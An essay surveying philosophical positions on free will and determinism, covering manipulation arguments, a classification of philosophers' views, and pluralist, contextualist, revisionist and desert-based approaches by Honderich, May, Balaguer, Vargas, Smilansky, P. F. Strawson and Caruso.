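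The conclusion of Alfred Mele's original zygote argument (2006), a manipulation argument, was that determinism precludes free will. But its premises, about Ernie and his likeness to ordinary determined people, imply only that nobody in a deterministic world is free. They don't imply that determinism is the reason, because Ernie is like ordinary people in other ways too, including that he didn't choose his own make-up. Since 2013 Mele has defended a version whose conclusion is only that free will and determinism can't exist together.

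Pereboom's four-case argument adds the claim that Professor Plum isn't responsible in any of the cases *because* causes beyond his control determined what he did. This claim is an answer to the explanation problem, so a critic could accept that Plum isn't responsible and still reject Pereboom's account of why.

Mickelson is one such critic. She imagines that neuroscientists cause Vik to go through a process of reasoning that ends with him killing his best friend. She assumes that Vik isn't free, and to find out why, she keeps everything else about him the same and changes how his world develops. The laws are deterministic in one version and probabilistic in another, and in a third events follow one another at random. If Vik is unfree in all three, Mickelson thinks we should infer that determinism isn't what makes him unfree.

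Mickelson argues that anyone who thinks every libertarian theory fails, and so that indeterminism never helps, has no good reason to blame determinism for anything. She also extends the argument beyond human beings, claiming that impossibilists have the advantage until someone finds a relevant difference between Vik and some possible being in some possible world. Like Strawson, she concludes that constitutive luck makes free will impossible.

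The test can mislead when one harmful condition replaces another. A houseplant that gets no water dies, and so does one that stands in a bucket of water for a month. Moving the plant from a dry shelf to the bucket wouldn't save it, but it doesn't follow that drought is harmless to plants. McKenna's imaginary philosopher likewise thinks that determinism and indeterminism each rule out free will, for different reasons. Mickelson can reply that a single explanation of why Vik is unfree under all laws is better than two separate ones. That preference is often sensible, and she presents her argument as an inference to the best explanation. But the two-part explanation remains possible, and many people who accept both the Consequence Argument and the luck objection hold something like it.

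Pereboom can resist at a different point. An agent-cause would differ from Vik and would need non-deterministic laws. So Pereboom can consistently treat determinism as the problem, as long as agent causation would give people control. Someone who thinks the Basic Argument applies equally to agent-causes will say that Pereboom has stopped his own argument too early.

### Where five philosophers stand

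Once the questions are separate, philosophers who would share a label on the two-way division come apart.

| | Could free will exist at all? | Could it exist together with determinism? | Which requirement would a determined person fail to meet? | What would stop her from meeting it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Lewis | Yes | Yes | None that matters | Nothing |
| Van Inwagen | Yes, and we have it | No | Being able to do otherwise | The remote past and the laws |
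| Pereboom | Yes, but only for agent-causes | No | Being the source of her action | Causes beyond her control that determine it |
| Neil Levy | No | No | Having control that luck doesn't undermine | Luck, especially in what she is like |
| Strawson | No | No | Being responsible for what she is like | The impossibility of creating oneself |

Lewis doesn't face the explanation problem, because he answers yes to the correlation problem. The other four answer no but disagree about nearly everything else.

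The last cell in van Inwagen's row needs a qualification. The Consequence Argument concludes that, necessarily, if determinism is true, nobody has a choice about anything. As Mickelson points out in a note, such a statement could be true even if the laws made no difference to anyone's freedom, just as it is necessarily true that if there are kittens, there are no round squares. Strictly, then, the argument answers only the correlation problem. But van Inwagen argues from the premise that the past and the laws entail Maria's vote, so it is natural to read him as holding that they explain the lack of choice.

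Pereboom and Strawson both think that free will requires being the source of one's actions, and that we lack free will. Pereboom thinks someone could in principle have the missing power, and that determinism is one of the things that would prevent it, but Strawson thinks nobody could have it, whatever the laws of physics were.

It is hard to say where Pereboom belongs on Vihvelin's classification. He counts as an incompatibilist if the agent-causes he thinks possible are enough like us to make a world a free will world. Campbell and colleagues think they aren't. On their view, ordinary human beings, with the powers we actually have, could never meet Pereboom's requirement, so they class him as holding that free will is impossible *for us*. If they are right, Vihvelin would have to call him an impossibilist, not an incompatibilist, although he has given one of the best-known arguments that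 determinism takes away free will.

Levy is the most confusing case. In *Hard Luck* (2011), he argues that luck takes away free will whatever the laws of nature are, so he agrees with Strawson that free will couldn't exist in a deterministic world. But he calls himself a *compatibilist*, because he thinks determinism isn't what takes it away. A reader who knew only the label would wrongly suppose that Levy thinks a determined Maria could be free. Mickelson has classified Levy in slightly different ways. In 2019 she grouped him with Strawson as someone who blames constitutive luck alone, but her 2023 chapter cites him for the suggestion that constitutive luck takes away free will in combination with luck in a person's circumstances.

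### The case for keeping two

There is a good argument for keeping the old pair of labels. If compatibilism is the view that some possible world contains both determinism and free people, and incompatibilism is the denial of that view, then one of the two must be true. A philosopher can be undecided, but she has no third answer to give. Mele and several others now use the words this way, and one advantage is that no impossibilist counts as a compatibilist.

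This usage has some historical support, though less than it might seem. When Keith Lehrer defined the terms in print in 1968, he made no claim about what explains what, and van Inwagen followed him. In 2015 Mickelson cited this against Vihvelin's view of what incompatibilists had traditionally wanted to say. But Lehrer, who introduced the term "incompatibilism", has since told her that he meant it to name a view about the *relevance* of determinism to free will, though his published definition did not include this.

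A better reason for keeping two is that it makes clear what a compatibilist has to defend. She thinks that Maria could be free in a deterministic world. She is mistaken if the Consequence Argument is sound, and also if the Basic Argument is sound, at least about the freedom that ultimate responsibility requires, so she needs a reply to each. Vihvelin's classification correctly presents the Basic Argument as a problem for both compatibilists and incompatibilists, but sharing the problem doesn't make it less pressing for compatibilists.

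This definition leaves out everything in the last two columns of the table. Van Inwagen and Strawson are both incompatibilists under it. Yet if physicists proved determinism true, van Inwagen would have to give up either his belief in free will or one of the premises of his argument, while Strawson would have nothing to change. If they proved it false, some incompatibilists would think that we might have free will after all, but Strawson would still think it impossible. We can't predict these reactions just from knowing that someone is an incompatibilist.

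Writers can also slide from the thin meaning to the thick one. Some philosophers define incompatibilism as the view that free will and determinism can't exist together, then write that determinism "threatens", "undermines" or "destroys" free will, which implies that determinism is what takes free will away. Campbell and colleagues find this slide in well-known recent books on the subject. Some writers also define one label thinly and the other thickly. If "compatibilism" means that free will and determinism can exist together, and "incompatibilism" means that determinism takes free will away, then both can be false. Strawson thinks both are false, but these definitions leave his view without a name, and a reader could easily suppose that refuting one view establishes the other.

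Mickelson would prefer to drop the words "compatibilism" and "incompatibilism" and say exactly what each philosopher holds. Van Inwagen and Pereboom would become "causal luck incompossibilists" and Strawson a "constitutive luck source incompatibilist". These names are accurate, but few people are likely to adopt them. It is simpler to keep the two words for the two answers to the correlation problem, and to treat an incompatibilist's account of what makes Maria unfree as a further claim that needs its own argument.

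## Positions that answer both yes and no, or set the question aside

If "free will" names one thing, that thing either can or can't exist in a deterministic world. Honderich, in *Ideas of the century*, thinks we have two ideas of freedom. He compares the question to whether it rained this morning in Highgate Wood. Normally it either did or didn't. But if there is one Highgate Wood in London and another somewhere else, it may have rained in one and not the other, so "yes" and "no" can both be correct.

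### Several freedoms

Honderich distinguishes two ideas of freedom, voluntariness and origination. *Voluntariness* is deciding as you want, without compulsion, from desires you embrace. A man in jail lacks it, and so does a woman who feels compelled to wash her hands forty times a day. *Origination* is making a decision that you control but that isn't the effect of anything. If someone tells a hurtful lie about your past and you believe he could have kept quiet with everything just as it was, you are thinking of origination. Determinism clearly allows voluntariness but rules out origination. So if determinism is true, Maria may have voted voluntarily, but she didn't originate her vote. Honderich concludes that compatibilism and incompatibilism are both false, because each assumes that we have a single settled idea of freedom.

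Honderich thinks the real difficulty is emotional. In *After compatibilism and incompatibilism* he describes it as coming to terms with the frustration of certain desires. Caruso (2018) explains in *Origination, Moral Responsibility, and Life-Hopes* that these desires are among people's hopes for their lives. Some of these hopes involve thinking that the future is still open and that one could overcome one's own nature. Honderich says that such a hope would collapse in anyone who really believed in determinism, and that believing in it has depressed him. Other hopes involve only acting on desires one embraces, and these survive the belief in determinism.

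The rain example supports less than Honderich needs. Its question has a plain answer once the speaker says which wood she means, and so does the question about determinism once she says which kind of freedom she means. Compatibilists and incompatibilists agree that determinism excludes uncaused decisions and that it doesn't mean everyone is physically restrained. They disagree about which kind of freedom blame requires. The two views are both false only if each includes the claim that we have just one idea of freedom, and the usual definitions don't include it.

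Robert Kane also recognises several freedoms, but he remains an incompatibilist. He accepts that freedom from coercion, compulsion and political oppression is worth wanting and could exist in a deterministic world. He thinks people also want to be the ultimate creators of their own purposes, which determinism would prevent, and he reserves the term "free will" for that power. A compatibilist can ask why anyone needs it. *Why the Free Will Debate Never Ends*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, reports that Kane considers the compatibilist's version "watered-down", a view that assumes something valuable is missing.

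### One concept with two ingredients

In *On the Very Concept of Free Will*, May (2014) doubts that "free will" is ambiguous. He thinks it is uncharitable to suppose that philosophers have been talking past one another, and that we shouldn't call a word ambiguous just to make a problem go away. He suggests that "free will" expresses one concept, which people apply by looking for two things. A person has *liberty* if she has at least two genuine options, and *ensurance* if her actions depend in the right way on her mental states and surroundings.

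On May's "cluster" theory, neither liberty nor ensurance is strictly necessary for free will. Many psychologists think that we sort fruit by how closely it resembles a typical fruit, so an apple is a better example than a fig, and no single feature decides the matter. May treats free will similarly. When liberty and ensurance are both present, people say that someone acted freely, and when both are absent they deny it. When only one is present, they are unsure. The two usually go together in everyday life, but the Consequence Argument makes it seem that determinism removes liberty, and the luck objection makes it seem that indeterminism removes ensurance. If free will strictly required both, it would seem to require determinism to be both true and false.

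May reports that his surveys found the pattern he predicted. He also cites an earlier experiment by Robert Woolfolk, John Doris and John Darley about Bill, whose wife has been having an affair with Frank. Hijackers take over a plane carrying both men and order Bill to kill Frank. The researchers varied how easily Bill could have resisted and how much he wanted to kill Frank, and both affected how responsible people thought he was. Otte (2015), in *Experimental Philosophy, Robert Kane, and the Concept of Free Will*, uses May's results against Kane's claims about what people believe before they study philosophy.

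May deliberately leaves "genuine option" vague, but philosophers disagree about what counts as one. On a dispositional theory of ability, Maria had two genuine options even if her choice was determined, so she has both ingredients and is clearly free. If the Consequence Argument is sound, she had only one option, and it is doubtful whether she is free. May's theory can't settle which of these is right. It might explain why people hesitate over Maria, but their hesitation doesn't show that there is no answer. People who know only that whales swim and have fins may be unsure whether whales are fish, but they can find out that whales are mammals.

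### Words that shift with the conversation

A word can have a single meaning and still be used to make different claims on different occasions, as "here" is. In 2001 John Hawthorne worked out how "freely" might be such a word, though *Non Relativist Contextualism about Free Will* (2010) points out that he didn't endorse the analysis. On this analysis, a juror named Maria voted freely only if nothing beyond her control causally explains her vote, except for things that we are properly ignoring. The jury foreman, who wants to know whether anyone bribed or threatened her, can properly ignore the early universe, but a philosopher who has just explained determinism can't. So the foreman can truly say that she voted freely, and the philosopher can truly say that she didn't.

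*Contextualizing Free Will* defends the general idea that the meaning of "free" shifts with context, but finds two faults in Hawthorne's version. His version seems ad hoc, since he gives no evidence from ordinary speech that "free" shifts in the way he describes. It also assumes that a determined person controls some of the causes of her action, which many incompatibilists deny.

The paper supplies the missing evidence with cases that don't involve determinism. Fred has paid for a bungee jump, but he is too frightened to jump and climbs back down. The organiser tells his assistant that it was Fred's free choice, since nobody forced him. Fred's girlfriend consoles him by saying that it wasn't his free choice, because he was too scared. Both remarks sound right in context. The paper's explanation is that freedom requires being able to do otherwise, and that "can" depends on which facts the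 speaker has in mind. The linguist Angelika Kratzer's example is "I cannot play the trombone", which might be true because I never learned, because I have asthma, or because my trombone is at the bottom of the sea. In the same way, Maria could have kept her hand down given her muscles and her wits, but not given the whole past and the laws of nature.

Contextualism fits the way people talk, but it doesn't reconcile the philosophers. When David Lewis discussed the Consequence Argument, he had the remote past and the laws of nature in mind, and he still said that a person whose actions are determined is able to do otherwise. If contextualism is right and philosophical discussion brings in those facts, what he said was false. Compatibilism would then be false whenever people discuss whether it is true.

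Contextualism also leaves open whose context matters when people in different contexts have to settle the same question. In another of the paper's cases, Carl, a 22-year-old gang member, puts a man in hospital for exchanging glances with Carl's girlfriend. The judge who sentences him to three years says he was free to walk out of the bar. His social worker says he wasn't, because violence is all he has ever known. Even if both use "free" correctly, Carl either deserves the three years or he doesn't, so we still have to choose between their contexts.

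### A question about a word

Balaguer, in *The Metaphysical Irrelevance of the Compatibilism Debate*, thinks that whether free will is compatible with determinism is mostly a question about language. He compares it to a dispute about an object that astronomers find beyond Pluto and name Wilma. The astronomers know its size, composition and orbit, but two linguists, Carstairs and Caruthers, disagree about whether the word "planet", as scientists use it, applies to Wilma. If Pluto counts as the ninth planet, the truth of "there is a tenth planet" depends on which linguist is right. But the linguists aren't doing astronomy, because the astronomers already know everything they wanted to know about Wilma.

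Balaguer recommends defining each kind of freedom separately. Hume-freedom, roughly the ability to do what you choose, is obviously compatible with determinism. Libertarian freedom obviously isn't, because its definition includes indeterminism. The remaining question is which kind the words "free will" refer to, but we would learn nothing new about how Maria makes decisions by answering it. It would be more useful to ask which kinds of freedom people have. In *A Dialogue on Free Will*, Balaguer adds that the ordinary concept is too imprecise to pick out one kind, so there is no fact of the matter about whether free will is compatible with determinism.

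Michael McKenna objected that, for most compatibilist theories, it is a real question whether the freedom they describe could exist in a deterministic world. For example, it isn't obvious that anyone in a deterministic world could pass Fischer and Ravizza's test, which depends on what counts as the same "mechanism". In *Replies to McKenna, Pereboom, and Kane*, Balaguer (2012) answers that such questions are hard only because terms like "same mechanism" are unclear, and that the answers become obvious once someone makes the terms precise. He says that if someone found a counterexample, he would accept it and agree that the question was partly about people.

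Balaguer's comparison with astronomy is less helpful when it comes to punishment, because nobody is punished on the basis of what we call Wilma. If a court punishes Maria for taking a bribe, it matters whether the freedom she had is enough to make the punishment fair, and choosing a name for that freedom doesn't settle this. Balaguer allows that the debate may matter morally. But he thinks "moral responsibility" is as imprecise as "free will", so each kind of freedom has a matching kind of responsibility, and there is no fact about which kind is the real one.

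### Changing the notion

Even if the ordinary notion of free will conflicts with determinism, we might do better to change it than to give it up. Manuel Vargas calls this view *revisionism*. He separates what people currently mean by "free will" from what they ought to mean, so he can give an incompatibilist answer about the first and a compatibilist answer about the second. He says in The Philosophers' Magazine that his revised free will is "even better than the real thing", because it exists. To those who say that revising the notion changes the subject, he replies with an imaginary person from the fourteenth century who has a pre-chemical theory of water. This person would be unreasonable to insist that either science will vindicate his theory or scientists will have "watered down the meaning of water".

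Daniel Dennett explains in the same article why many people aren't satisfied. He likes to quote the magician Lee Siegel, who noticed that people use "real magic" to mean miracles, which don't happen, and don't count conjuring tricks, which do. Many people think of free will in the same way.

The comparison with water has a limit. Chemists could correct people's beliefs about water because everyone could point to the stuff in rivers and cups and ask what it was. We can't point to a sample of free will unless we first agree on what free will is supposed to do. If it is supposed to make people deserve blame, a revised notion counts as free will only if it can do that, and incompatibilists deny that it can. Vargas can answer that praise and blame are worth keeping for another reason, that they help people become more sensitive to moral considerations. That may justify blaming Maria, but someone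 who thinks she has to deserve the blame will still say that he has changed the subject.

### Partly deserved

In *Further Thoughts on Compatibility Dualism*, Smilansky (2025) argues that compatibilism and "denialism", his word for the view that we lack free will and moral responsibility, are each right about part of responsibility. He assumes that nobody has libertarian free will. Most philosophers think we must then choose between the two views. Smilansky calls this the "Assumption of Monism" and thinks it is a mistake. Both sides agree that a man who chose schnitzel for lunch would have had spaghetti if he had preferred it, and that he would have chosen schnitzel again if everything had been exactly the same. They disagree about how high to set the bar for responsibility, and Smilansky sees no reason to use only one bar.

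In support of the compatibilist, he says that if therapy cures a woman of compulsive hand-washing, she becomes much freer, even if determinism is true and the therapy was bound to work. It would be monstrous to punish a one-year-old for waking his parents because he wants milk, but not to punish a seventeen-year-old for the same thing. Ignoring these differences would disrespect people as agents.

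In support of the denialist, Smilansky describes a prisoner who committed a serious crime deliberately and while of sound mind. He has no excuse, and prison is ruining his life. Yet everything he did was "an unfolding of the given", because he had no opportunity to be formed differently. Smilansky thinks the punishment is deserved in one way and unjust in another, so we should go on holding people responsible, but less harshly than we do.

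Tamler Sommers complained that it is unclear what it means for a punishment to be both just and unjust. Jeppsson (2015), in *A Coherent and Comprehensible Interpretation of Saul Smilansky's Dualism*, answers by restating Smilansky's view in terms of reasons that other reasons can outweigh. Suppose a woman steals your wallet in a pub. If someone had drugged her and she mistook the wallet for her own, you have no reason to blame her. If she stole it for reasons of her own, respecting her as an agent gives you a reason to blame her. But you might have stolen too with her genes and upbringing, and respecting her also means taking that into account, which gives you a reason not to blame her. One value can support both sides, just as a parent who wants her child to be happy has a reason to buy sweets and a reason not to. The harsher a punishment is, the stronger the reason against it, so even a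 guilty person's sentence can be too severe.

As Jeppsson says, this makes the view coherent but doesn't make it true. A compatibilist will deny that the remote causes of a theft are any reason to go easy on the thief, and Pereboom will deny that stealing for reasons of her own makes her deserve anything. Smilansky has to answer both. His examples are less convincing against Pereboom, who can agree that the therapy gives the woman a valuable kind of control and that reproaching a teenager teaches him to behave better. Smilansky insists that blame is also a fitting response to what someone did, but that is what he and Pereboom disagree about.

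Smilansky also argues that denying desert would have terrible effects. Some people who deny it would detain dangerous people much as we quarantine the sick. Smilansky thinks that if nobody deserves detention, we would have to compensate detainees with very comfortable conditions, which he calls "funishment", and this would encourage crime. If he is right, we have a reason to keep treating people as if they deserved punishment, but it doesn't follow that they do deserve it.

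### Resentment without a theory

P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, thought that holding people responsible can be justified without a theory of free will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* among three 1960s works that transformed the debate, along with Ginet's early version of the Consequence Argument and Frankfurt's attack on the principle of alternate possibilities. Strawson hoped to reconcile the two sides but warned that his lecture was "likely to seem wrongheaded to everyone".

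Strawson wrote about what he called the *reactive attitudes*, such as resentment, gratitude and indignation, which are responses to the good or ill will that people show. If Maria treads on your hand, you may resent it, but you will probably stop if you learn that she slipped, or that she is a small child or severely disturbed. Determinism doesn't imply that everyone is always slipping or disturbed, so it gives us neither of the usual reasons to stop resenting people. Strawson thought that we couldn't give up these attitudes altogether, because we would then have to treat everyone as something to manage or cure. He added that if we could choose, we should decide by asking what human life would gain or lose, and the truth of determinism wouldn't settle that.

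But an attitude isn't fair just because we can't give it up. R. Jay Wallace, who developed Strawson's approach in 1994, argued that the usual excuses don't depend on a lack of opportunity to do otherwise, so they wouldn't apply to everyone if determinism were true. Smilansky replies that even if Wallace is right about the usual excuses, blaming people for what they had no opportunity to avoid may be unfair for another reason.

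Practices of blame also vary. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich says that in most small-scale societies people can be blamed for things they didn't intend. If such practices need no outside justification, it is hard to say what would be wrong with punishing a man for his brother's crime. A follower of Strawson can answer that people can criticise one part of a practice by appealing to another. This is a good answer, but incompatibilists can use it too. We already excuse people for what they couldn't help, and if the Consequence Argument is sound, determinism would give everyone that excuse.

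### One sense of responsibility

Caruso thinks philosophers can avoid much of this by agreeing to discuss the control that basic desert requires. To illustrate basic desert, he imagines a judge who knows everything about everyone and decides, after they die, whether to treat some better than others. The judge may or may not have created them. By then, rewards and punishments can't deter or improve anybody, so if it would still be right to treat people even slightly differently because of what they did, the only reason could be that they deserved it.

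Caruso then asks whether determinism is compatible with the free will that this kind of desert requires. He argues that Honderich has to say no, because Honderich thinks voluntariness isn't enough to support the responsibility that goes with origination. Caruso concludes that Honderich is a traditional incompatibilist and, since Honderich also believes in determinism, should call himself a sceptic about free will.

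This is a convincing reply to Honderich, and it also helps with some of the others. Whatever "freely" means in different conversations, the judge has to treat Maria in one way or another. Smilansky objects that talk of basic desert makes desert seem like something "free floating", and that people who can't believe in such a thing then give up on desert entirely. But he also says that compatibilist desert looks back at what a person did and doesn't depend on good consequences or on any contract, which seems to fit Caruso's definition. If so, Smilansky has answered yes, and he should want the judge to treat a juror who voted honestly somewhat differently from one who took a bribe, though the difference would be smaller than a libertarian would want.

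Balaguer asks philosophers to define each kind of freedom precisely and expects the disagreement about determinism to disappear once they do. Caruso has offered a definition, and people still disagree. Balaguer could reply that "deserve" is unclear too. But two people can both use the word to mean that the judge should treat Maria worse even if no good would come of it, and still disagree about whether he should. Their disagreement is then about morality rather than the meaning of a word. Balaguer may still be right that settling it would tell us nothing about how Maria's mind works.

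This doesn't force Vargas or P. F. Strawson to answer. Vargas can leave the question open because he justifies blame by what it does for us. Strawson would probably distrust the example because resentment and gratitude belong to relationships, and the judge has none with the people he judges. Both have shown that one can go on blaming people without answering Caruso's question, but not that the question is confused.

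So there is a yes-or-no question here, but Caruso also claims that it is the central one. He gives four reasons: his definition is neutral, it fits common sense, it captures what matters in practice, and without it we would struggle to see what the dispute is about. Van Inwagen uses "free will" to mean only the ability to do otherwise, so he wouldn't accept Caruso's definition, and his dispute with Lewis is easy to understand without mentioning desert. The surveys are too mixed to show that the definition fits common sense. The practical reason is the best one, because many people defend harsh punishment by saying that criminals deserve it.

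For that purpose, though, a yes or no isn't very informative. Caruso asks whether people in a deterministic world could deserve any difference in treatment, "however slight". Someone might think that Maria, in such a world, would deserve a reproach for taking a bribe, but not ten years in prison. That person would count as a compatibilist, and might still agree with Pereboom that nobody deserves a long sentence.
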